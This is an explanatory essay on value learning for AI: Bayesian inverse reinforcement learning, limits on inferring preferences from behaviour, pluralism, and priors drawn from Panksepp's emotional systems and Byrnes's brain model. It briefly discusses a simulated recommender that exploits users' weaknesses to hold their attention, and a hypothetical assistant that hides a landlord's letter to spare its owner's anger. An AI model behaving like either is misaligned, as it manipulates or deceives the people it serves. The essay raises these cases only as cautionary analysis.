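# Structured priors for learning human values in AI systems

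## What a prior over human values is and why learning needs one

Value learning is the problem of building an AI system that infers what people value from their behaviour, judgements or feedback, and then acts on those inferences. Alternatively, a designer could write the values down in advance. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, call programming a person's preferences directly "difficult, verging on impossible". Because of this difficulty, most work on the subject starts from data.

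Suppose a household assistant sets out tea and coffee for one person every morning and records that she takes tea nine times in ten. To serve her on a day when she is too busy to choose, or in a café that has neither drink, the assistant needs a guess about the preferences that explain her choices. Researchers usually express such a guess as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, which the system then tries to make large. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) observes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

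A record of a person's drink choices does not show why she made them. She may like the taste, want less caffeine, be saving money, or take whichever cup is nearer. All of these explanations fit the record, but they predict different orders in a café. A learner that favours one explanation before seeing the data has a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its hypotheses in advance. A structured prior also assumes some organisation of values, such as a short list of things that people care about, or known relations between them. Several research programmes propose to take that structure from theories of human nature. Judging these proposals requires knowing how a prior affects learning and which gaps it fills that more data would not.

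### Bayes' rule and a model of choice

The standard way to combine a prior with observations is Bayes' rule. Ramachandran and Amir applied it to IRL in 2007, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the usual form:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function and D is the set of observed choices. P(R) is the prior. The likelihood, P(D|R), is the probability of those choices if R were the person's reward function. The posterior, P(R|D), is the probability the learner should give R after seeing the choices. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the rule gives the candidates' relative probabilities.

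The likelihood requires a model of how people get from what they want to what they do. Most Bayesian IRL uses the Boltzmann model, which *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) writes as:

P(a|s,R) = e^(αQ(s,a,R)) / Σ e^(αQ(s,a′,R)), summed over all available actions a′

In this formula, s is the situation, a is an action, and Q is the total reward expected from taking that action and continuing from there. The rationality factor α sets how closely choices follow reward. At α = 0 the person picks at random, and as α grows she picks the best option more reliably. For a single choice between tea and coffee, Q is the reward, and the formula simplifies to P(tea) = 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), where Δ is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee.

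Suppose the assistant is weighing two hypotheses about the tea drinker. Either she is indifferent (αΔ = 0), or she favours tea enough to take it 90% of the time (αΔ of about 2.2). A run of nine teas and one coffee has a probability of about 0.001 if she is indifferent and about 0.039 if she favours tea, a ratio of roughly 40. If the assistant began by thinking indifference ten times likelier, it should now think the preference for tea four times likelier. Another hundred mornings of the same would make its prior almost irrelevant. Priors normally matter while data is scarce and lose their influence as it accumulates. In the harder cases, the prior still matters however much data the assistant collects.

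### Where a theory of human nature can enter

In principle a reward function could be any table of numbers, with one entry per outcome. To keep the problem manageable, designers often write it as a weighted sum:

R(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

Each φ is a value dimension, such as care or security, on which every outcome x gets a score. Each w is the weight the person gives to that dimension, and the full set of weights is her value profile. Suppose the assistant scores drinks for comfort, alertness and thrift, with tea at (3, 1, 2) and coffee at (1, 3, 1). Then tea beats coffee by twice the weight on comfort, minus twice the weight on alertness, plus the weight on thrift. With α set to 1, that difference has to be about 2.2. A person could reach it with a weight of 1.1 on comfort alone, 2.2 on thrift alone, or 2.1 on comfort and 1 on alertness. Given a choice between an expensive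 hot chocolate and free tap water, the person who weights only comfort would take the chocolate, and the person who weights only thrift would take the water. Choices between tea and coffee can't distinguish these people, so the assistant must either see other kinds of choice or rely on its prior.

Extending the model to many people brings out four places where a theory of human nature can enter. Let person i have weights that come from a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a table of how far weights spread and how they move together:

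R_i(x) = Σ_k w_ik φ_k(x), with w_i ~ N(μ, Σ)

A theory of human values can most obviously inform the prior through φ, the choice of dimensions. For example, a proposal to start from the emotions that humans share with other mammals would use a handful of emotional systems as the dimensions. A theory can also inform μ and the diagonal of Σ by stating how much a typical person cares about each dimension and how much individuals vary. The other entries of Σ describe how the weights vary together. If people who prize security tend to care little for novelty, a learner that has only observed someone's choices about locks and insurance can already infer something about her taste in holidays. Finally, φ, μ and Σ have no subscript i because the model assumes they are the same for everyone. A learner can therefore use what it has learned from a thousand people to learn the next person's values faster,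 provided that her values have the same dimensions.

At each of these points, the theory can enter as a hard constraint or as a soft prior. A hard constraint excludes a possibility regardless of the data, whereas a soft prior makes it unlikely but still allows the learner to accept it given enough evidence. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the common soft priors, which are a uniform prior when the designer knows only the range of the rewards and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when the designer expects rewards near particular values. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays there. The learner therefore can't find a reward function outside the hypothesis space, which is the set of reward functions that start above zero.

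The model above puts a soft constraint on weights. It makes an unusual value profile improbable, but enough choices consistent with that profile will outweigh the prior. Its constraint on dimensions is absolute, because leaving a dimension out of φ permanently sets its weight to zero for everyone. A designer could apply the same theory less strictly by keeping several hundred dimensions and favouring the ones the theory names.

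### Fewer dimensions need fewer examples

The practical argument for a short list is that a system can learn it from fewer comparisons. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies a learner that sees n noisy choices between pairs of options. Each option has d features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Error is the average squared gap between the estimated and the true difference in reward within each pair. When all d features may matter, the best error that any method can guarantee is of order d/n, so twice as many features require about twice as many comparisons for the same error. When only k of the features have nonzero weight, and the learner does not know which, Yao and colleagues prove that the guarantee improves to order (k/n) log(d/k).

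A rough calculation shows how much a theory of values could help a learner. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate features, of which seven matter. Ignoring constants, the error is about 1,000/n for a learner that assumes nothing, 35/n for one that assumes only that seven features matter, and 7/n for one that knows which seven. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that few features matter, which requires almost no theory of human nature. Knowing the right seven reduces the error by a further factor of about five. That is useful when human judgements are expensive to collect, but it is much smaller than the factor of about 140 between the first learner and the third.

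Sparsity can be hard or soft. A hard prior caps the number of non-zero weights at k. It achieves the best rate, but the learner would have to search through every possible set of k features. The practical substitute is a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which is equivalent to a Laplacian prior with its peak at zero. It does not require k in advance, and it comes close to the best rate as long as the features are not too strongly correlated. Yao and colleagues tried the penalty on reward models, networks that predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. When they trained only the last layer of a small Llama model, with 2,048 features, the penalty improved accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%. On one dataset, the learner kept about 4.5% of the features after 800 comparisons and about 7.5% after 3,200, as it should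 with more evidence under a soft prior. These features are coordinates inside a language model that nobody chose for their human meaning, so the experiment supports sparsity but is not evidence for or against any particular list of values.

The rate d/n also leaves out the error that arises when the true reasons are not among the d features. Suppose the assistant tracks only comfort and thrift, but the woman drinks tea because her grandmother did. The assistant will attribute her choice to comfort or thrift, and observing ten thousand more mornings will only make it more confident. Statisticians call this error bias, and unlike sampling error, it does not shrink as n grows. A shorter list of features reduces sampling error but risks more bias, which can leave the assistant confident in the wrong explanation.

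### What behaviour cannot settle

It would be natural to hope that with unlimited data a learner could do without assumptions altogether. Some of the obstacles are minor. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves every preference in the same order. Behaviour that unfolds over time brings a subtler ambiguity. For any function h of the situation, the reward

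r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r, where s′ is the situation that follows and β discounts the future. It is as if someone paid the woman a fee for entering a room and charged her the equivalent for leaving it: her best route through the house stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains however rich the data. It does have a remedy, though. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching the same agent in two environments that work differently enough fixes the reward up to a constant.

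*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation could not help. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy proves this. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

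Results of this kind usually go away once the learner prefers simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that the preference does not help here. At least three absurd pairs are about as short as any pair that fits:

- a planner that follows the policy no matter what, with a reward of zero everywhere
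- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy dictates and 0 for anything else
- the greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that the person minimises the negative of that reward

Whatever the right pair (p, R) is, reversing both signs gives a pair (−p, −R) that produces identical behaviour from a program of about the same length. A learner that relies on simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

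The tea drinker illustrates this. If she chooses tea nine times in ten, the Boltzmann model gives αΔ = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. Her choices determine this product but not α or Δ separately. She may have α = 1 and a preference for tea of 2.2, or she may choose more reliably, with α = 2.2 and a milder preference of 1. She may also have α = −1 and a preference of −2.2, which would make her a coffee lover who tends to take the drink she likes less. All three versions predict tea 90% of the time, so their likelihoods are equal for any sequence of choices. If the assistant starts out thinking the anti-rational coffee lover is a thousand times less likely than the ordinary tea lover, that ratio will be the same after a million cups. A helpful assistant should serve tea to either tea lover but coffee to the coffee lover, and it can decide which to serve only by making an assumption about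 her.

People sometimes choose the opposite of what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test called "Less Is More", in which a child points at one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule, so they get fewer. An observer who inferred their values directly from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. People don't draw that conclusion because they already assume that small children like treats and have poor self-control.

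Watching people in more situations is not enough by itself to learn what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker hand in which Alice calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he has the winning hand. In this hand, the two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other. A human observer could work out which one Alice has by watching her play other hands, but only because, as the paper points out, humans already make many assumptions about one another.

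The existence of a planner for every reward is a theorem, and the sign reversal is nearly as certain, since it needs only a programming language in which negation takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of numerical detail to describe, people disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has yet found a simple recipe. A reasonable objection is that physics also allows absurd pairs, such as empty initial conditions with a "law of nature" that lists everything that ever happened, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The sensible pair might be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if brains really do work by something like goals and planning. This objection weakens the conjecture, but the problem with the tea drinker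 remains because it comes from the sign reversal, which does not rely on the conjecture.

Learning a person's values requires a normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as her value and what counts as her mistake. Gorman and Armstrong express this as H(R,p) > H(π), meaning that the pair of reward and planner contains more information than the policy π, so the extra information has to come from a source other than the policy. One of their examples of a normative assumption is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values take precedence over tastes. They think that a complete handwritten list of such assumptions would be prohibitively complex.

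Gorman and Armstrong also simulate a video recommender whose users each have five preferences and five irrational weaknesses, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. A system that knows both and picks the video most likely to hold the user to the end succeeds about 77% of the time, but leaves users worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that picks what users would actually prefer holds them only 46% of the time, but the average reward is about +3. Gorman and Armstrong set the payoffs themselves, so the sizes of these rewards mean little. The rewards differ in sign because the first system counts a user's susceptibility to a video as liking it.

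None of this shows that the normative assumption should be a list of innate values. A list of dimensions would not solve the problem by itself, because even with a perfect list, reversing the sign of every weight together with the sign of α leaves the behaviour unchanged. To rule out the reversed values, a designer must assume something about the planner (that people get what they want more often than they would by chance) or about the sign of some weight (that people would rather avoid pain, other things equal). A theory of basic emotions might supply assumptions about signs, since fear and pain are unpleasant on almost any account, but common sense also supplies quite a few.

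### Innate, heritable, universal and worth promoting

Advocates of a theory-based prior often describe its dimensions as innate or universal, which can easily lead to the idea that an AI system ought to serve them. This reasoning involves four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A trait is innate if it is organised in advance of experience. Ariew (1996) gives the example of mallards, which tend to develop their courtship behaviour even when experimenters rear them in isolation, with no chance to learn it. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz counted whatever an animal does not learn as innate. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, treat innateness as a matter of degree: a trait is innate to the extent that its causes lie within the organism at its origin. Other philosophers would drop the notion as confused. None of these accounts requires innate traits to be unchangeable.

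Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that goes with genetic variation. Researchers often estimate it by checking whether identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. A trait can be innate without being heritable. Discover's *Who knows heritability and what do they know* gives the example of fingers. Genes specify how many fingers people have, but almost everyone has the same number, so there is very little variation for a heritability estimate to explain. Similarly, a value dimension could be innate and show no heritability because everyone has it to the same degree. And if twin studies found that the weight people put on tradition was highly heritable, that would explain some of the differences between people, but it would not show that tradition is a basic dimension of the human mind.

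A value is universal if it turns up in every human society. A universal value need not be innate, because people everywhere face many of the same problems, just as every society that boils food has some sort of pot. A learner that serves living adults can use a universal dimension of value whatever its origin. If the dimension is innate, there is more reason to expect it in people nobody has surveyed yet. People who share a dimension may still give it different weights. *DVMap* (2026) analysed answers to the World Values Survey and found wide disagreement within the United States on nearly half of the questions. In particular areas of value, a person's religion, income or occupation could predict their answers much better than their country did.

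Whether a value is worth promoting is a moral question that the other three claims do not answer. Even if favouring one's own group turned out to be innate, heritable and universal, that would not settle whether a machine should help people do it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly criticises IRL as a whole for treating descriptive facts about human behaviour as norms for an AI system, which it calls "the is-ought gap presented as a modeling choice". Using a prior from psychology or biology does not close that gap, because the findings behind it are descriptive too.

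### Pluralistic alignment

If people share the same value dimensions but weight them differently, a learner has to handle those differences. Pluralistic alignment means fitting AI behaviour to people whose values differ, instead of to one average standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual way of training language models on human preferences assumes a fit to the average person, and so treats variation between people as noise. In the tea model, if a learner pools the choices of a hundred devoted tea drinkers and a hundred devoted coffee drinkers and fits a single Boltzmann chooser, its estimate of αΔ is zero. That estimate describes someone who either doesn't care or picks at random, and nobody in the group fits either description.

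Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable one can take on a particular perspective on request. A distributional one gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. A prior over values does not determine which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives to permit, or which population to match, so these decisions must be made separately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a good score on a test of this kind shows a match with a specified population under specified conditions, and should not be treated as a timeless measure of human values.

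A structured prior suits the steerable form particularly well. Everyone gets the same dimensions, and steering the system towards one person means loading her weights. This approach treats a person with unusual weights as fairly as anyone else, but someone who cares about something the dimensions leave out fares worse, because no setting of the weights will represent her.

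## The seven emotional systems shared by mammals

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposes choosing the value dimensions by starting from the values humans share with other mammals. It suggests that what people call human values consists of these shared values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. The shared values would supply the starting assumptions for an AI system that learns by watching people, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and the system would revise those assumptions as it saw more.

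Sarma and Hay argue that history and human reasoning produced much of what people call "values", so they don't equate human values with mammalian ones. In their view, a learner could start with mammalian values and pick up the rest later. They imagine a system with a mammalian core working through all the world's digitised books and films and gradually learning to represent the finer detail of human society.

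Sarma and Hay also hope that many conflicts between people are shallower than they look. In an example they take from negotiation theory, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first wants spice and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. This works less well for someone who wants the Indian restaurant because her family has always celebrated there. Her reason comes from history, the third part of the decomposition, and they give no rule for whether a system should treat it as a value in its own right. They say only that whether such values survive in the system depends partly on whether they still mean anything once other problems have gone away.

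### What each system does

For the mammalian part, Sarma and Hay draw on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp (1943–2017). According to *Affect before diagnosis* (2026), he spent nearly five decades mapping emotion in several species using lesions, drugs, electrical stimulation deep in the brain and measurements of brain chemistry. He concluded that mammals share a set of emotional states that arise in evolutionarily old regions below the cortex and do not derive from thinking. He wrote their names in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words.

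Three of the regions come up repeatedly. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hormones and bodily drives. The amygdala is a cluster of cells deep in the temporal lobe, and the periaqueductal gray (PAG) is a column of cells in the midbrain.

| System | What it does | Brain regions that Sarma and Hay list |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Drives exploration and the search for food or shelter, and energises the other systems | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
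| RAGE | Drives an animal at a specific threat | Medial amygdala, medial hypothalamus, PAG |
| FEAR | Makes an animal freeze, and later try to flee | Central amygdala, anterior and medial hypothalamus, dorsal PAG |
| LUST | Drives courtship and reproduction | Anterior and ventromedial hypothalamus |
| CARE | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones | Ventromedial hypothalamus, oxytocin system |
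| PANIC/GRIEF | Causes pain at separation, which pushes animals back towards company | PAG, ventral septal area, anterior cingulate |
| PLAY | Produces mock fights and other games that build bonds and skills | Midline thalamus, though less precisely localised |

The hypothalamus appears in four rows and the PAG in three, so the systems are overlapping networks, not separate organs. The list may also be incomplete. *Recognition of the neurobiological insults imposed by complex trauma* (2015) mentions that many clinical researchers would add shame, whose possible origin in the midbrain is hard to study in laboratory animals. If shame belongs on the list, Panksepp would have had trouble finding it with his methods.

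### Why a better start might prevent harm

Sarma and Hay argue for using these systems because the closer a learner's starting assumptions are to the truth, the fewer examples it needs to build a usable model. If the learner acts in the world while it learns, it will make mistakes, so needing fewer examples means doing less damage. Sarma and Hay add that an informative prior might make some methods practical that would otherwise take too much computation.

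In one of their examples, a household robot looking for something to cook correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious but fails to recognise that the family loves it. A robot that started with something like CARE and PANIC/GRIEF would already expect people to form attachments and to suffer when they lose them. It would still have to learn that this family is attached to this pet, but watching the children with it for a few evenings might be enough.

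The first half of the argument fits the results of Yao and colleagues, but learning from fewer examples helps only if the seven systems are the right ones. A robot that started with the wrong ones might quickly become confident and stop asking questions. With fewer examples, people would then have less chance to notice the problem.

Sarma and Hay describe their prior only in words. Their paper contains no probability distribution over reward functions, no learning algorithm and no experiment. To express the prior as the weighted sum from the previous section, a designer would have to write a function that scores any outcome on each system. For example, the function would have to score how much CARE there is in a cup of tea that a husband brings upstairs, and how much in a life insurance policy. The designer would also need typical weights for the seven systems and an account of how the mammalian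 part combines with cognition and culture, which Sarma and Hay mention but barely describe.

The theory could help most with the signs of the weights, which behaviour alone cannot determine. A designer could reasonably assume that, other things equal, people like CARE and PLAY and dislike FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF. The other three systems are less useful here. Sarma and Hay say that SEEKING can go with good or bad feelings, that LUST becomes unpleasant when unsatisfied, and that RAGE is usually unpleasant but can bring triumph when the animal wins.

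They do suggest a way to test the idea. Once inverse reinforcement learning can handle large collections of video, researchers could infer goals separately from clips of people and clips of other mammals, then compare the two. They also mention clips of non-mammals and of people from different cultures. If the hypothesis is right, humans and other mammals should share many goals, and presumably more than either shares with lizards. Neither this paper nor the 2017 follow-up reports running the test.

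Anyone who ran this experiment would need to choose the clips carefully. Sarma and Hay mention YouTube as a source, and point to the popularity of videos about unlikely animal friendships as a sign of how universal mammalian emotions are. But people upload and share such videos because the animals seem human, so a sample from YouTube would exaggerate how closely animals resemble people. The choice of features matters too, because the learner must describe a dog's goals and a person's in the same terms to compare them. If the experimenter supplies Panksepp's seven systems as those terms, the comparison can't show that they were the wrong ones.

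### Checking the science first

A prior of this kind is only as reliable as the findings behind it. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (Sarma, Hay and Safron, 2017) proposes an organised effort to repeat the key studies on the neuropsychology of human values. By then, large replication projects had failed to reproduce many published results in psychology and other fields.

Because nobody can repeat every study, Sarma and colleagues propose concentrating on "linchpin" results, whose successful replication would raise confidence in a whole body of work. Researchers would nominate studies on an open, wiki-style site and debate them until they agreed on priorities, perhaps using the Delphi protocol, a structured method for collecting expert opinion. For conflicts between theories, rather than doubts about a single experiment, Sarma and colleagues suggest workshops and special journal issues. They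 do not say which studies should come first or who would coordinate the work.

The main candidate for attention that Sarma and colleagues identify is the dispute over where emotions come from. Panksepp and others trace emotions to programs that evolution has conserved, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that people largely construct their emotions. Sarma and colleagues report her view that much of the older literature may rest on questionable interpretations of studies that don't generalise well. Replication can only partly settle this objection. Repeating an experiment can confirm that stimulating a certain spot in a cat's brain makes it attack, but the two sides would still disagree about whether the cat's state is the same as a person's anger.

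### Conserved or constructed

According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (2026), constructionists hold that an emotion arises when the brain makes sense of sensations from the body and the world, using concepts learned from experience and from other people. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* (2024) gives the example of someone whose brain anticipates a bear and the bad feelings an attack would bring, and categorises the experience as fear. In this account, the feelings that the brain categorises vary only in how pleasant they are and how aroused the person is.

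If Panksepp is right, a designer can use the same seven dimensions for everyone, and the learner only has to learn the weights. If Barrett is right, people everywhere share much less, and the learner has to get the finer dimensions from each person's culture and history.

Some of the best recent evidence for conservation across mammals comes from Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*. They directed puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for a while, and the people described the puffs as unpleasant. Ketamine, which blunts emotion, spared the quick blink but reduced the longer closure in both species. People on the drug still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant. In both species, recordings from inside the brain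 showed a fast signal that spread widely, followed by a slower pattern that persisted.

This would be hard to explain if mammals had no emotional machinery in common. But one unpleasant stimulus can't show that there are seven systems, and the details don't entirely fit Panksepp's theory. Kauvar and colleagues found activity across the whole brain, including the cortex. When they inhibited the part of the mouse thalamus that relays touch from the eye to the cortex, the longer closure shrank relative to the blink. A state that began and ended in old subcortical circuits should have depended less on that relay.

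A study of fear provides evidence on the other side. In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) showed 21 people clips of about 20 seconds each, featuring spiders, heights and social encounters, and asked them to rate their fear after each one. The three situations activated different areas of the brain. Northeastern University, where Satpute works, presents this as undermining the long-dominant idea of a single fear circuit. The sample is small, though, and a defender of Panksepp could reply that different sights engage different parts of the cortex on the way to a common circuit in the midbrain, where brain scanners resolve detail poorly.

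That reply is harder to make against *Human threat circuits* (Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues, 2023). The paper reports that threats of pain, an aggressive member of one's own species and a predator produce distinct activations within the human amygdala and hypothalamus, the regions that Panksepp's followers assign to FEAR. So FEAR could be several systems, even if evolution conserved every one of them. A learner with a single FEAR dimension would then generalise too far. For example, it might conclude from a woman's refusal to climb ladders that she would pay a lot to avoid public speaking.

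Basic emotion theorists and constructionists still disagree. Van Heijst and colleagues suggested that basic emotion theory explains bodily states, while constructionist theory explains the feelings that follow. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) replied in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* that this division fundamentally misrepresents their theory.

### Asking people about the seven systems

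Much of the human evidence for Panksepp's list comes from the Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales, a questionnaire he and two colleagues published in 2003. It asks people how much they agree with statements such as "When I am frustrated, I usually get angry". It covers six of the seven systems. The designers left out LUST, partly because they doubted that people would answer frankly.

If the six systems are distinct, answers about one system should correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about the others, but often they don't. *Testing Different Versions of the Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales* (Pedersen, Johansen and colleagues, 2014) reports that a six-factor model fitted poorly or at best moderately when the questionnaire was given to 546 Norwegian patients, most of whom had personality disorders. It notes that most earlier studies had also failed to confirm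 six factors. *The future of the Affective Neuroscience Personality Scales* (Montag, Solms and colleagues, 2022), co-written by one of the questionnaire's designers, acknowledges that the six scales usually fall into two groups, positive and negative emotions. It calls this "somewhat troubling", but also cites two versions that did yield six factors.

A shorter version of the questionnaire does better. *The German version of the brief affective neuroscience personality scales* (Fuchshuber, Prandstätter and colleagues, 2023) added a LUST scale and tested the full set on 926 German speakers. A model with seven correlated factors fitted well, but one that grouped the seven under two broader factors fitted almost as well, and FEAR and SADNESS (the questionnaire's name for PANIC/GRIEF) correlated at 0.62.

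These correlations don't refute Panksepp, because distinct systems can vary together, just as people with long arms tend to have long legs. Questionnaires measure how people differ, so they can help to fill in Σ, the part of the prior that describes how weights vary together. They are much weaker evidence about which dimensions belong in φ.

Montag, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Nature and Nurture for Individual Differences*, surveyed 795 twins and siblings and estimated heritabilities from 33% for SEEKING to 69% for PLAY. These figures don't mean that PLAY is twice as innate as SEEKING, which, on Panksepp's account, every mammal needs to find food.

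Özkarar-Gradwohl and Turnbull (2026), in *Can culture and universalism co-exist in affective neuroscience?*, nevertheless consider the universality of these traits "well established". They cite translations into more than a dozen languages and a meta-analysis of 21 samples from 12 countries, in which the scales correlated with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. For example, PLAY correlated with extraversion and SEEKING with openness. This is decent evidence that the questionnaire works similarly in different countries, but it compares self-reports with other self-reports, so it cannot trace either to circuits below the cortex. Few studies with the scales include any biological measurement, as Montag and colleagues conceded in 2022. Some patterns also vary by country. Women generally report more CARE than men, but not in China or Japan.

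### From emotion to value

Even if Panksepp was right about all seven systems, a designer would still have to get from emotions to values, and the literature makes that step look easier than it is. The twin study calls the systems part of the brain's "primal value" systems, with "reward and punishment" in brackets. Similarly, Rolls's *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) treats emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce and that supply the goals of action. In this sense, an animal values whatever it will work to get or avoid. People also use "values" to mean what they would stand by on reflection, which is closer to what an assistant ought to serve.

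Few people would want a machine to promote RAGE, even though it has as good a claim to be innate as any other system on the list. The twin study describes its function as acquiring resources and holding on to them. Fuchshuber and colleagues list its triggers as frustration, restraint, threats, lost resources and social rejection.

If a household assistant's reward function has a RAGE dimension with a positive weight, the assistant has a reason to provoke its owner. A negative weight would also give it bad incentives, although it seems more sensible and matches Gorman and Armstrong's normative assumption about anger. To minimise anger, the assistant would let its owner win every game of chess and hide the letter from the landlord who is cheating her, even though she would probably rather be angry and get her deposit back.

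The assistant would do better to treat her anger as evidence that someone has threatened something she cares about, such as her money or her standing. RAGE would then move out of the list of value dimensions and into the likelihood, the part of the model that connects what a person values to what she does. The list would instead need entries for money and standing, which Panksepp's theory doesn't provide.

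FEAR and PANIC/GRIEF raise the same difficulty, since a widow may not want anyone to take her grief away. Even with CARE, some judgement has to come from outside the theory. Most people approve of a mother who puts her own child first, but not if she does so as the official who allocates school places.

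## Innate social drives as a reward function

Panksepp's list starts from emotions that already function. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, starts earlier, with the mechanisms that turn a newborn into an adult who cares about things. He thinks evolution gave people a powerful general learner and a set of fixed reactions that reward and punish it, and that a person's values result from decades of this training. This prior describes the process that produces values but leaves the values themselves largely open.

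In the model from the first section, each person had weights w on dimensions φ that everyone shared. Byrnes does not write his theory as a formula, but it amounts to something like this:

(φ_i, w_i) = L(θ_i, e_i)

Here θ_i is the strength of each of person i's innate drives, e_i is her experience and L is the learning process. The theory constrains θ and L. Learning produces both the dimensions and the weights, so people can differ in what they care about as well as in how much. The hypothesis space now includes the woman who drinks tea because her grandmother did. The drawback is that an assistant could not work out what this prior implies about her without simulating her childhood, which nobody knows how to do. Byrnes mostly intends a different use, which is to write something like θ into an AI system as its own reward function and let the system develop values from there. His proposal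 is therefore more about which values an AI should have than about how it should infer people's values.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised 2026), Byrnes divides the brain by whether a region has to learn its content. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he puts it at over 90% of the brain's volume. It begins life with learning rules and a wiring plan but no knowledge, so its outputs are useless to the animal at first. The genome directly specifies the circuits of the Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. One such circuit is a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity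 to pain.

The Steering Subsystem trains the Learning Subsystem, mostly by sending it rewards. Byrnes uses this to explain why squirrels learn to do squirrel things and people learn to do human things, even though their learning algorithms are broadly similar. In the same way, one machine learning program can master chess or Go depending on which game the programmer rewards.

Innate drives are different from goals. Someone may badly want to get out of debt, but no circuit in the brainstem represents debt. The goal develops from innate drives and a great deal of learning. Byrnes does not expect the drives to match English words one to one.

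The division also explains why the brain processes sight twice. A mouse runs when a dark blob expands above it, because the blob is often a bird. Its visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will do this, so it can't connect them to the circuit for running away. A separate, cruder visual system, the superior colliculus in the midbrain, detects the blob without learning.

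Byrnes thinks that a few innate drives, such as curiosity, may be necessary for intelligence, but that social drives are not. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some social drives yet understand the world well. If he is right, an AI system built along these lines would not become kind as it became more intelligent unless its developers built in the relevant drives.

### How a fixed circuit can react to a learned concept

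The mouse's method works for blobs but not for insults. Suppose a colleague's remark about politics implies that a man is stupid. He formed his concepts of the colleague, politics and implication during his lifetime, and they are stored among a vast number of unlabeled patterns. Yet the remark hurts, so some innate circuit must have responded to it. Byrnes calls the question of how it could do so the symbol grounding problem. Saying that the man learned the connection doesn't solve the problem, because learning needs a signal, which something has to supply.

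*Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later chapter of the series, begins with an easier case, imprinting in goslings. A gosling follows whatever it imprinted on between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother but possibly a boot. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like and, during those hours, trains what he calls a Thought Assessor, a learned predictor whose output runs down a fixed line to the Steering Subsystem. The training then stops permanently, and the line now carries detailed learned information about one particular goose. Because the genome specifies the line, an innate circuit at the other end can use this information to reward the gosling for staying close.

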